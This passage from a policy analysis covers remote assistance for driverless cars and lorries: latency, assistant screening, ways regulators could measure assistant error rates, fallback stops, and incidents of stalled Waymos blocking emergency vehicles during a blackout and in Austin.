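No federal standards govern remote assistance in the United States, so companies set their own. Average one-way delays range from about 100 to 300 milliseconds, and May Mobility reported a worst case of 500. According to the senator's report, research suggests that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but nobody has established a limit for remote assistance. The limit probably depends on the task, because a half-second delay matters far more when someone is steering a moving car than when they are answering a question about a parked bus.

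Waymo tests its assistants for drug use, colour blindness and spatial recognition. Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, limits personal device use and irrelevant conversation in the workspace (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Its assistants work 12-hour shifts with breaks. Long shifts may be less harmful here than in constant monitoring, because requests alert assistants when they need to pay attention, but fatigue can still make a hurried "No" more likely.

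Regulators can easily check licences and rest periods, but these checks would provide little evidence of whether the assistants' answers are right. To measure that, companies could mix recorded scenes with known answers, including buses with partly hidden stop arms, into the assistants' ordinary work and report the error rates. Regulators could also require companies to disclose how often cars ask for help and how often they act on a wrong answer.

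### Stopping without human help

A vehicle that can stay safe without a reply from its remote operators depends much less on how good they are. Aurora says that if nobody answers a request, its lorry makes a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the motorway.

The car on East Oltorf Street had already stopped safely. It would have stayed there if a rule had barred it from passing a possible school bus until it detected that the lights were off and the arms folded in, or until the bus drove away. Such a wait usually lasts about a minute, but a bus that has broken down with its lights flashing would block the car for much longer. The software could therefore ask for help after several minutes, when a person could review the recording without rushing.

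A vehicle that stops in the wrong place can also cause harm. During a blackout in San Francisco, hundreds of Waymos stalled in intersections and blocked emergency vehicles, according to School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*. In Austin, a police officer responding to a mass shooting had to leave the scene to move a stalled Waymo. The city has logged 230 problems with self-driving cars since 2023, including blocked traffic, The Texas Tribune (2026) reports.

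Remote staff can help with a stalled car, but a blackout leaves many cars needing help at once. If 700 cars stop and 70 assistants need 30 seconds for each, the last car waits five minutes. If each case takes three minutes, it waits half an hour. Only Waymo's Event Response Team can move a stopped car, so the queue for cars that need moving would be longer. A company therefore needs either software that can clear a junction on its own when the traffic lights are dark, or enough authorised staff for its worst day instead of an average one.
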